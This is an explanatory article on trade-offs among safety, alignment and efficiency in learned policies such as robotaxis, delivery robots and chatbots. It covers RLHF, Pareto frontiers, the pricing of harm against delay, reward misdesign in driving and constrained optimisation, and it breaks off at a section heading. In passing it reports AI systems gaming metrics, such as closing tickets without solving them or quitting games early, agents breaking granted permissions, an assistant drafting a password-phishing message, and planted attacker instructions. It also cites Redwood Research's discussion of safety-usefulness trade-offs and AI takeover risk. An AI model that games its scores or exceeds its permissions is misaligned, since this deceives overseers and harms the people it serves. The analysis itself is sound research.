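# Trade-offs among safety, alignment and efficiency in learned policies that act among people

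## Safety, alignment and efficiency defined for a policy that acts among people

A learned policy is a rule, acquired through training, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Such policies drive taxis, steer delivery robots along pavements, answer questions, run commands on people's computers and pick the next video in a feed. A policy is deployed when it is used on real tasks and its actions affect real people. People want a deployed policy to harm nobody (safety), do what they meant (alignment) and get the work done using an acceptable amount of time, money and attention (efficiency). Researchers disagree about how much a gain in one of these must reduce another.

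### How training produces a policy

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal description. At each moment the system is in some state *s*. The policy, π, assigns to that state either one action or a set of probabilities over several actions. The action changes the world, which leads to a new state. For a taxi, the state might be the positions and speeds of everything near the car, and the actions are steering and braking. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A modern system stores its policy in the numerical settings of a neural network, which are adjusted by training rather than written by hand.

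The most direct way to train a policy is imitation. Engineers record what skilled people do in many situations and adjust the network until it does much the same. Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks. Somebody has to be able to give good demonstrations, the policy struggles to outperform the person it copies, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. (A driver who speeds may well prefer a taxi that doesn't.)

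Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training favours policies that collect more of it. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, which is the average over many runs of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where *a* is the action taken in each state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy can surpass its teachers this way, since nothing ties it to what they did. But everything now hangs on the reward function. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly. A household robot or a car in a busy street has no such answer key.

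Training on human preferences uses people's comparisons in place of an answer key. A person sees two stretches of behaviour, or two replies to the same question, and picks the better one. A separate model then learns to score behaviour so that its scores reproduce these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 at 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The learned score then serves as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the general scheme, collecting comparisons alternates with further training.

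The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of general-purpose assistants combine these methods. Developers first pre-train a model on huge quantities of text and other data. They then train it further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, with rewards from human judgements or automatic checks.

Demonstrations, reward functions and comparisons are all measurable proxies for what somebody wants, so a policy trained on them is not trained on the goal itself. Its training score therefore cannot establish whether it is safe, aligned or efficient, and each of these properties needs its own measure.

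### Three measures

Safety is how rarely and how mildly a policy harms anyone, including people who are not its users. It can be measured as expected harm, which is the sum of each harmful outcome's probability times its severity, per unit of use, such as a million kilometres or a thousand tasks. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only above some threshold of severity, so a chatbot's clumsy sentence is merely a defect. Expected harm also covers only dangers whose probabilities are known. A taxi company with years of data from dry cities has a decent estimate for those conditions but almost none for snow. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore define safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty about unforeseen harms. How much harm is acceptable is a social judgement, and it varies between technologies. They note that the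 public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft.

Alignment is how closely the policy's actions match what the people it acts for intend, as opposed to what earned a high score in training. It can be measured as the share of actions that those people would reject on reflection, once they know what the policy did and what came of it. This differs a little from a common usage. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, even if it lacks the ability to succeed. A count of rejected actions cannot see trying. It lumps an honest failure together with a pursuit of the wrong goal, which is a real loss, but it has the advantage that somebody can actually collect it. (Whose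 intentions should count is a dispute of its own. Anwar and colleagues fix on the developer's.)

The words "on reflection" matter because people may rate a policy differently once they learn the outcome. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people each shopped with the help of one of two chatbots, both trained on feedback from a language model standing in for customers. The model judged the first chatbot's conversations as soon as they ended, but saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging the second's. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. At the end of the conversation, they rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65 while the second's barely changed,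 at 3.71, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%. A survey at the end of the chat would therefore have shown little difference in alignment. The outcome here was a single fact that was easy to check. Measuring reflection will be much harder when an outcome takes years to show, as with the choice of a degree course.

Efficiency is the useful work done per unit of time, money and human attention. These are three separate ratios, and a policy can score well on one and badly on another. A coding agent that finishes in ten minutes but stops forty times to ask for approval is quick and cheap but uses a lot of human attention.

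A policy can meet one of the three demands and fail another. For example, a hospital delivery robot that halts whenever a person is within five metres is safe in a busy corridor because it never hits anyone, but it also never completes a delivery.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a message in the style of a bank, worded so that an elderly neighbour will hand over her password. The assistant writes it promptly and well, and the user, on reflection, is delighted. By the measures above, the assistant is efficient and aligned with its user, but the message harms the neighbour. Bengio and colleagues report well-documented use of AI systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, though systematic data on how common and severe such harms are remain limited. Anwar and colleagues' definition of safety counts only unplanned harms, so it would exclude the harm to the neighbour,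 which the user planned. A definition that covers everyone a policy's actions affect has to include her.

The last case is a customer-service system whose owner scores it on tickets closed per hour. It learns to close tickets with a polite paragraph that solves nothing. The system is fast and does little harm, but it is doing the wrong task. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing agents with the same fault, such as one that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The customer-service system is efficient by its owner's measure, but not if efficiency means doing work that is useful to the customer. Whoever reports efficiency has to say who judged the value of the work, or the figure will hide a failure of alignment.

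A single score hides these differences. Li and Zhao (2026) make this point in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* about agents, which are systems that call tools, move money or delete records for a user. The common test checks only whether the agent refused malicious requests and complied with harmless ones. Li and Zhao would instead ask three yes-or-no questions about each action: whether it accomplished what the user intended, whether it stayed within the authority the user had granted, and whether it was free of instructions planted by an attacker. If two agents tidy a folder, one with access to that folder alone and the other with access to the whole account, the common test gives them the same score. I think that objection is decisive against the test as a measure of safety.

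Li and Zhao go further and call the "alignment tax" an artefact of this scoring. The term refers to the loss in other abilities caused by training a model to be safe or to follow intentions. Their claim is less convincing, because a model that could perfectly tell malicious requests from harmless ones would get full marks on both, so the scoring does not by itself force a trade-off. The trade-off appears when a model cannot tell them apart, and the loss is real for the people using that model.

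### Dominance and the frontier

When policies are judged on safety, alignment and efficiency, there may be no single best one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a journey across town, where the car may be faster and more comfortable than the subway but also more expensive and less reliable. Which is better depends on how much the traveller values speed, comfort, cost and reliability.

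Some comparisons need no such decision. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the three measures, each defined so that higher is better, then π dominates π′ when Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every *i* and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some *i*. The Pareto frontier is the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. Any available policy that does better than a frontier policy on one measure does worse on at least one other.

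Some invented figures for a pavement delivery robot make this concrete.

| Policy | Harm per 10,000 trips (severity points) | Actions customers would reject | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 1 | 4% | 3 |
| Brisk | 3 | 4% | 6 |
| Old software | 3 | 6% | 5 |

Brisk dominates the old software because it does the same harm, draws fewer rejections and makes more deliveries. Nobody has a reason to keep the old software, whatever their values. The definition does not rank Cautious against Brisk. The parked robot is also on the frontier, because no other policy does less harm. Being on the frontier is therefore a weak recommendation, since it means only that a policy is not dominated and does not settle which of the remaining policies to choose.

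An operator who switches from Brisk to Cautious moves along the frontier, giving up three deliveries an hour to reduce harm. Suppose instead that engineers fit a better pedestrian sensor and retrain, and the new policy scores 1, 3% and 6. It dominates both Brisk and Cautious, so the frontier has moved outward. Safety has improved without a loss on the other two measures, though the sensor's price should also be counted.

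Much of the disagreement over trade-offs is about which of these movements is happening, and a single before-and-after comparison often doesn't show which. Suppose an operator replaces Brisk with a policy that has a harm of 1, rejections of 4% and five deliveries an hour. The frontier has moved outward, because the old frontier offered at most three deliveries an hour at that level of harm. Deliveries still fell because the operator used part of the gain to be more cautious, so a comparison with Brisk alone would suggest that safety had reduced efficiency. Seeing the outward movement requires results for the old methods at several settings, and published comparisons often give only one.

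Results are easier to interpret when both figures improve. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports a method for training language models directly on written safety policies. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same small model, the method reduced the success rate of attacks in one test from 17.0% to 13.6% and raised compliance with harmless requests in another from 67.2% to 87.6%. A model that had only learned to refuse more often would have complied with fewer harmless requests. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares three versions of an agent on tasks where its permissions were restricted. All three reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so counting goals reached would not distinguish them. The version trained only on the task reached the goal without breaking the restrictions in 25.0% of attempts, the untrained base version in 72.9%, and the version trained with a penalty for violations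 in 91.7%. The penalised version also did more authorised work than the base.

These results show that some policies in use are well inside the frontier, but not that the frontier can be pushed out indefinitely. Anwar and colleagues point to a trade-off in the control of simple industrial plants, where a guarantee against the worst disturbance reduces average performance. They find the evidence mixed for language models. Some methods have improved safety and performance together, but some theorists argue that assured safety will require large sacrifices.

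### What people add

When a policy acts among people, the measures described so far depend on how people respond as well as on the policy itself. For example, a navigation app may correctly predict that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert, but the prediction becomes wrong when a thousand drivers follow it and jam the road.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the mathematics of such cases. Write θ for a model's settings, z for a case it meets, and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on that case. An ordinary test averages the error over a fixed collection of past cases. After release, the cases come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model itself, and the quantity that matters is the performative risk:

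PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The settings θ enter twice because they affect both the model's errors and the world it makes predictions about. Their example of a bank shows two ways a model can change that world. If the model predicts a high risk of default, the bank may charge the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers who learn how the model works can also change their payment habits to suit it, which breaks the patterns it learned from.

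The same holds for expected harm, rejected actions and useful work. A developer who measures all three before release is measuring them with people who have not yet met the policy. After release, the scores can rise or fall with no change in the software, and a policy that dominated its rival in testing may stop doing so. The rewards in a policy's environment can matter in a similar way. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which copies of an agent multiply only if they take the action their environment rewards. An agent that cares only about completing tasks thrives when the environment rewards only completion, but fails when rewards also depend on conduct. This result comes from a model, not from observing deployed systems, but it gives a reason to distrust a good record from a test environment that never rewarded good conduct.

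Four views of how safety, alignment and efficiency relate start from this common ground. On the first, harm and delay are both undesirable, and a designer should decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of harm, then seek the best overall result. On the second, safety is a constraint that a policy must respect whatever it would gain by violating it. Supporters of the third attribute most of the conflict to policies that predict people badly, and expect better models of people to remove it. On the fourth, people's reactions determine how safe a policy is, so the same software may be safe in one town and dangerous in another.

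## The view that harm and delay should be priced against each other

Any moving taxi can hit someone, so an operator who wants no risk has to keep the fleet parked. Anyone who deploys a policy has accepted some harm in return for some useful work, even if they never wrote down how much. Supporters of this view think deployers should openly state the exchange rate, which is how much of one good, such as time saved, people accept in return for a given amount of harm. They argue that a hidden rate is less honest and wastes both lives and time.

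The rate at which people trade harm against delay can be worked out from what they do, even if no legislature has voted on it. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that the higher limit raised speeds by only about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4%, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. This meant that about 125,000 hours of travel were saved for each life lost. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

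Governments also set such prices openly. The value of a statistical life is the total a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.7 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that figure for 2024. The department also prices time, partly because safety rules sometimes slow travel, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value of an hour of personal travel as $21.80 in 2024 dollars.

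Dividing the price of a death by the price of an hour of travel gives about 630,000 hours per death, five times the rate that the states accepted. Part of the gap exists because the department values an hour of travel at less than an hour's pay. Valuing it at California's average wage of $37.78 would give about 360,000 hours, still nearly three times the states' rate. Americans have also grown richer since 1987 and can afford more safety, so the comparison does not prove the states wrong.

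The argument from waste is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to agree on how much delay is acceptable to prevent a death. Suppose a taxi company slows its cars on quiet main roads, which adds 2 million passenger-hours of delay for each death prevented, but not near schools, where slowing down would add only 50,000. It could relax the first rule until one more person is expected to die, and slow its cars near schools until two fewer are. Expected deaths would fall by one and passengers would save 1.9 million hours. The company could have found this improvement by comparing the two rates. If it set a single limit on the hours of delay per death prevented, it would adopt every measure below that limit and reject every measure above it.

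### Choosing a point with weights

The usual way to build exchange rates into a policy is a weighted sum. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are again the measures of safety, alignment and efficiency, the policy's score is

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃,

where the weights are zero or positive. A gain of one unit in V₁ makes up for a loss of w₁/w₂ units in V₂, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate.

The invented delivery robots from the previous section show how the weights determine which point on the frontier is best. If each point of harm counts as much as λ deliveries an hour, and customers' rejections are left aside, Brisk (six deliveries an hour, harm of 3) scores 6 − 3λ, Cautious (three deliveries an hour, harm of 1) scores 3 − λ, and the parked robot scores 0. Brisk scores highest if λ is below 1.5, Cautious if it is between 1.5 and 3, and the parked robot if it is above 3. Any weight on rejections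 raises the upper limit, since customers reject everything the parked robot does. An operator who runs Cautious has in effect chosen a λ between 1.5 and 3, even if they deny weighing harm against deliveries.

When every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted total is always on the frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. But a policy can be on the frontier without winning under any weighting. For example, three policies might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two measures, weighted w and 1 − w. Their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never wins. Yet neither of the others dominates it, since each scores 0 on a measure where the third scores 0.45. An engineer who tried every weighting would find only the two extremes and might conclude that no compromise existed.

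Supporters of pricing have two answers. The first is to choose between the extreme policies by coin toss each morning, which gives an average of (0.5, 0.5) and beats the compromise on both measures. Someone who cares only about long-run averages therefore has no reason to choose the compromise, but people who share a street with the policy would still be in danger on about half of all days. The second answer is to replace the sum with a score that rewards balance, such as the lower of the two measures, which gives 0 for each extreme policy and 0.45 for the compromise. This score still trades harm against delay, but at a rate that changes from point to point. The defect is therefore an objection to fixed weights, not to pricing in general.

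Developers use the same weighted sum to train language models on several goals at once, such as being informative and being brief. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) objects that the choice of weights is often subjective and strongly affects the result. Its method recalculates the weights during training, and the paper proves that under certain conditions training ends at a point where no small adjustment would improve every goal at once. In a test on GPT-2, a small model, the method did better on both sentiment and length than training with fixed weights. This spares developers some tuning, but many points can have this property, and nobody has decided that the one where training stops is the right one.

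*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) produced three variants of one policy for a physical robot by changing what the policy's score penalised. It started from OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot-arm movements. The robot attempted each task many times, and each attempt's score was a weighted sum of three terms: whether it succeeded, the probability the model assigned to its movements, and a term that fell as penalties for things such as collisions or a long path rose. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely relative to low-scoring ones. A stricter threshold for collision penalties produced the safety variant, and a stricter one for path penalties produced the efficiency variant. The collisions were with objects, not people.

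| Variant | Collision rate, real robot | Steps per task, real robot | Success rate, real robot | Collision rate, simulation | Steps per task, simulation | Success rate, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3% | 142.3 | 34.6% | 66.5% | 72.7 | 27.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 146.1 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 74.5 | 37.0% |
| Efficiency | 58.5% | 125.8 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 64.9 | 38.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 131.7 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70.2 | 42.5% |

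The task-completion variant dominates the starting model in both settings, so the starting model was inside the frontier. No trained variant dominates another. On the real robot, moving from the efficiency variant to the task-completion variant adds about 0.3 steps for each percentage point of collisions avoided. Moving on to the safety variant lowers the success rate by four points and adds about 1.6 steps for each point of collisions avoided. Avoiding collisions took more extra steps as fewer were left to avoid, and a designer can use this exchange rate to decide when to stop trading speed for safety.

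Measuring that rate in simulation can be misleading. In simulation, the efficiency variant took fewer steps than the task-completion variant and collided slightly less, but on the real robot it collided far more often. A developer who relied on the simulator would have concluded that the extra speed did not increase collisions.

### Better techniques or a larger budget

Buck Shlegeris applies similar reasoning to whole companies in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He models an AI developer as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can improve the techniques, so that each unit of lost usefulness yields more safety, which pushes the frontier outward. They can also increase the amount of usefulness the developer will sacrifice. A developer willing to sacrifice a little might adopt a few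 safety measures, while one willing to sacrifice a great deal might not release a model whose risks it cannot reduce. One way to measure the sacrifice is by speed. For example, a safety measure might slow the developer's progress by 20% compared with ignoring the risk altogether.

The model assumes that the developer adopts whichever measures give the most safety for their cost. Shlegeris describes two situations in which this is plausible. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under pressure, perhaps from a competitor a year behind. If further progress brings this developer diminishing benefits, capabilities research can lead it to spend more on safety, though Shlegeris expects the effect to be weak because advances leak to competitors.

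In the second situation, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions, up to some overall limit, to people such as valued employees who could resign. If those employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that improve safety most within that limit.

Shlegeris also says that the model fails when a developer is responding to people with different ideas about what is safe, because the developer will then do as little as it can to satisfy them. Staff who haven't thought carefully about safety may be content with a measure that does little. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators who require particular measures must choose them in advance, partly for how easily an inspector can check them. A legal limit on the yearly probability of an AI takeover would lead developers to make efficient trade-offs again, but Shlegeris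 doubts that any government will set one near the level of risk that companies will actually take. Where the model fails, Shlegeris would judge each proposal by its safety benefit and its political feasibility, which depends only partly on the burden to the developer.

This seriously limits the argument from waste. The taxi company could swap one rule for a better one because it controlled both and counted deaths the same way under each. When one group demands safety and another supplies it, stating how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a given harm helps only if both groups mean the same thing by safety. Shlegeris expects the development of dangerous AI to involve both kinds of situation.

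### What published driving rewards were willing to accept

When a driving policy is trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function sets the trade-off between harm and delay. It might add points for progress and deduct points for a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the trade-offs that such points implied. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers who had designed the rewards. They were able to do the calculation for nine of the ten.

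They first compared a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total. This mistake is easy to make. If a function awards one point for every 100 metres and deducts 20 for a crash, a car that crashes after five kilometres scores 30 points more than a parked one.

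They then added a journey that reaches its destination and asked how much risk of a crash each function would accept before it favoured staying parked. Let G be the total reward for a journey and p the probability of arriving safely. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash),

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

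At this value of p there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the distance, so the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip. If a ten-kilometre trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 90, then p is 0.9 and there are nine successful trips per crash. Driving then scores as well as staying parked even with one crash every 95 kilometres. To raise that distance to 100,000 kilometres, the function would have to deduct about 100,000 points per crash.

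For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, using police-reported crashes and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real standards do not apply. All nine came from research projects, so they are not evidence of what commercial robotaxi companies use.

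A researcher might defend a small crash penalty by pointing out that a beginner crashes constantly. If the penalty is too large, the policy will correctly learn not to drive and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the task should determine how much risk is acceptable, regardless of how well the learner currently drives. Developers can start from a policy that already drives competently, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

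The weights in these projects were hardly prices in the sense that supporters of pricing intend. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the car's driving. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward was also based on habits instead of outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues point out that trading one real outcome for another, such as fuel for time, can leave people better off overall, whereas a policy can collect points for good habits while sacrificing every outcome people wanted from them.

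Even a real outcome is easy to score badly. If a scoring function rewards the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, summed over everyone the drive affects, and using the value of a statistical life as the price of a death. Anyone could then compare the policy's prices with those used in other public decisions. Some outcomes are hard to price, such as the fear a passenger feels when the car brakes later than expected. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that reward design gets too little attention, and adds that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

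The exchange rates between harm and delay that engineers wrote down were absurd, which a critic can cite against pricing, but the audit was possible only because the rates were written down. A policy trained purely by imitating drivers also has an exchange rate, but there is no list of points from which to calculate it. On this evidence, explicit rates are still better than hidden ones, provided somebody checks them before the policy is used on a street.

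### When a valuable task outbids a rule

Carefully chosen weights can still fail if some tasks are worth far more than others. Brennan and colleagues show this in their model of agents that multiply only if they take the rewarded action. In their example, an assistant receives a request to share a document. It can complete the task by sending the document or respect a rule of conduct by withholding it. The urgency of the request sets the task stakes, u_T, and the sensitivity of the information sets the conduct stakes, u_C.

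In each round, all copies of the agent face the same situation and the same verdict from people. If people reward sending 80% of the time, a population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its copies send. A population in which every copy sends dies out the first time people reward withholding. In this model, a policy is therefore better the more closely the frequency of its actions matches the frequency with which people reward them, and the best policy never sends in situations where people never reward sending.

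An agent with fixed weights sends the document with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_C·u_C − θ_T·u_T)),

where θ_T and θ_C are the weights on the task and on conduct, the same in every situation. Now keep the sensitivity fixed and make the request more urgent. As u_T grows, the exponent falls without limit and P approaches 1. This happens for any positive θ_T, however large θ_C is, and it happens even where people would never approve of sending.

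Brennan and colleagues use an example with 144 situations. In 60 of them, the information is so sensitive that people never reward sending it. The best fixed weights for this environment are 2.18 on the task and 2.98 on conduct. For a document with conduct stakes of 2.5, which people never want sent, the formula gives a probability of sending of about 0.5% when the task stakes are 1 and about 29% when they are 3, the highest task stakes in the example. Above task stakes of 3.4, the agent sends the document more often than not, and at 5 it does so 97% of the time. Setting the task weight θ_T to zero makes urgency irrelevant, but then the probability of sending, P, can never exceed one half, so the agent withholds many documents that people wanted sent.

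They compare this with a policy that counts, separately for each situation, how often people have rewarded sending. After 20,000 rounds, it had lost about a fifteenth as much growth through poor choices as the best fixed weights had. Urgency does not affect its choices because the count leaves urgency out. But it needed about 1,260 rounds of experience to overtake the fixed weights, and in a new situation it falls back on its initial assumption.

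A supporter of pricing can reply that the policy is meant to give way when enough is at stake. If an ambulance crew urgently needs a patient's record, most people would want the assistant to send it. The result counts against pricing only if there are things people would refuse at any stakes, and those who treat safety as a limit believe there are. The model also doesn't rule out scores. The counting policy can be written as a comparison of two scores, one for each action, and it is distinctive because experience can change those scores situation by situation.

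In practice, weights on harm and delay that work for everyday requests may still fail on a request more valuable than any the developer tried. An assistant also often learns how urgent a request is from the person making it, and someone who wants a confidential file has an obvious reason to invent an emergency. A simple test based on the model is to hold the sensitivity of the information fixed, vary the urgency, and see whether violations become more common.

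### People who never agreed to the risk

A passenger in a fast taxi saves time and accepts some of the risk, while a cyclist in the next lane gains nothing and bears a risk she never agreed to. One objection is that a designer who weighs her possible injuries against the passenger's minutes allows other people to trade away her safety.

A cyclist is better off when a self-driving taxi's reward function counts harm to her than when it leaves her out. The taxi will pass her at some speed and distance either way, and without a term for her, training will not penalize a close pass. Knox and colleagues, quoting earlier work, write that leaving an outcome out of a reward function "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. They list pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among the people whose interests a driving policy should serve. Even setting a fixed passing distance means weighing her safety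 against delay, because whoever chose it could have chosen a wider one.

That settles whether to count bystanders, but not how to share the risk. A plain sum does not change if one expected death a year moves from willing passengers to the residents of a single street. A designer can give harm to bystanders three times the weight of harm to passengers, but must then justify that number. Prices based on what people would pay are lower for poor people, who can pay less, so a company that calculated a separate price for each neighbourhood would have a reason to send its fastest taxis through the poorest ones. A single national figure, like that of the US Department of Transportation, avoids this. The cyclist still has not consented to the risk, but if the company publishes the figure, she can at least contest it before the taxis arrive.

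## The view that safety is a limit and not a price

Many people see safety as a constraint on which learned policies a designer may choose. Similarly, a hotel owner may not brick up a fire exit to make room for another bedroom, however much the bedroom would earn. On this view, a cyclist who never agreed to the risk from a self-driving taxi has a claim that the passengers' saved minutes cannot outweigh, so the designer should look for the most useful policy only among those that respect that claim.

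A fixed penalty for harm stops protecting the cyclist once a trip becomes valuable enough, just as urgency eventually outweighed the rule against sending the document in Brennan and colleagues' model. A limit applies however high the stakes are. It also removes the reason to invent an emergency, since urgency no longer changes what the assistant does.

Limits are also easier for outsiders to check. An inspector needs only a measurement to tell whether a robot has exceeded a limit, whereas to judge whether a company has weighed harm against delay correctly, she must know what each outcome is worth. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added such measurements to existing simulated tests of robot arms, which had mainly recorded whether the robot finished its task. The limits come from safety standards, hardware specifications and practical references, not from the behaviour of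 the robots under test. For example, a robot must not press on anything with more than 200 newtons, or tilt a held object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. For each of the nine policies tested on kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit. A yes-or-no check would treat a force of 201 newtons the same as one of 500, so the benchmark also scores how far the worst violation went.

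Measurements are less conclusive when the harm is rare. After 1,000 runs without an injury, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Confirming a limit of one injury per million runs with the same confidence would take about three million runs without an injury.

### Maximising reward under a limit

The standard formal version of this view is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a cost, which is a second number that the system receives when it does harm. If J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

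maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A designer who worries about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost and its own limit. Nobody has to decide how many deliveries an injury is worth, only how much harm is too much.

Suppose a delivery company has two policies. The fast one earns 10 a day and does 0.20 units of harm, and the slow one earns 6 and does 0.02. The company must keep its average daily harm to 0.05 or less. If it runs the fast policy on a share *p* of days and the slow one on the rest, its average harm is 0.02 + 0.18*p*, which reaches the limit when *p* is one sixth. Its average earnings are then 6 + 4/6, or about 6.67 a day, and no other mixture earns more within the limit.

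With two policies anyone can do this sum by hand. A neural network can represent a vast number of policies, so developers usually turn to the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a penalty and keeps adjusting the penalty's size:

1. Choose a starting penalty λ per unit of harm, such as zero.
2. Train the policy to maximise J_R − λJ_C, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Measure the policy's average harm. If it exceeds the limit, raise λ. If it is below the limit, lower λ, but never below zero.
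4. Return to step 2.

A simple rule for step 3 adds η(J_C − d) to λ, where η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 100, the delivery company's training would go as follows.

| Round | Penalty λ | Fast policy's score | Slow policy's score | Better policy | Harm minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | Fast | +0.15 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.00 | 5.70 | Fast | +0.15 |
| 3 | 30 | 4.00 | 5.40 | Slow | −0.03 |
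| 4 | 27 | 4.60 | 5.46 | Slow | −0.03 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.20 | 5.52 | Slow | −0.03 |
| 6 | 21 | 5.80 | 5.58 | Fast | +0.15 |
| 7 | 36 | 2.80 | 5.28 | Slow | −0.03 |

The penalty then falls by 3 a round until it is back at 21 in round 12, when training picks the fast policy again. From round 6 on, training picks the fast policy once every six rounds, which is the best mixture, but it never settles. If a developer stopped after round 6 and released that round's policy, it would do four times the permitted harm. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's known weaknesses. Smaller adjustments keep the penalty closer to 22.2, the value at which the two policies tie.

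That value is a price of about 22, the difference in earnings between the policies (4 units) divided by the difference in harm (0.18 units). Relaxing the limit by 0.01 would therefore add about 0.22 to the company's earnings. At present the company behaves as if it valued a unit of harm at about 22 units of earnings, though it may say that it refuses to trade harm for money. Supporters of pricing would want it to compare this figure with the prices that its other limits imply, as the taxi company compared its two speed rules.

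A limit and a price lead to different decisions when circumstances change. If demand grows and the fast policy now earns 20, a company that charges itself 22 per unit of harm will run that policy every day, and its average harm will be 0.20. A company with a limit of 0.05 will still run it one day in six, and the implied price will rise to about 78. Whether keeping to the limit is stubborn or admirable depends on the harm. Most customers would accept a few more scratched parcels in return for much better service, but when the harm is injury to pedestrians, supporters of limits think the growth in demand is irrelevant.

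The company's solution should also trouble them because it meets the limit only on average. On one day in six the company sends out a policy that does four times the permitted harm, and the people who meet the robots that day get no benefit from the five safer days. A limit of 0.05 on each day's expected harm would rule out the fast policy and reduce earnings from 6.67 to 6.

### Limits in training: Safe RLHF and SafeVLA

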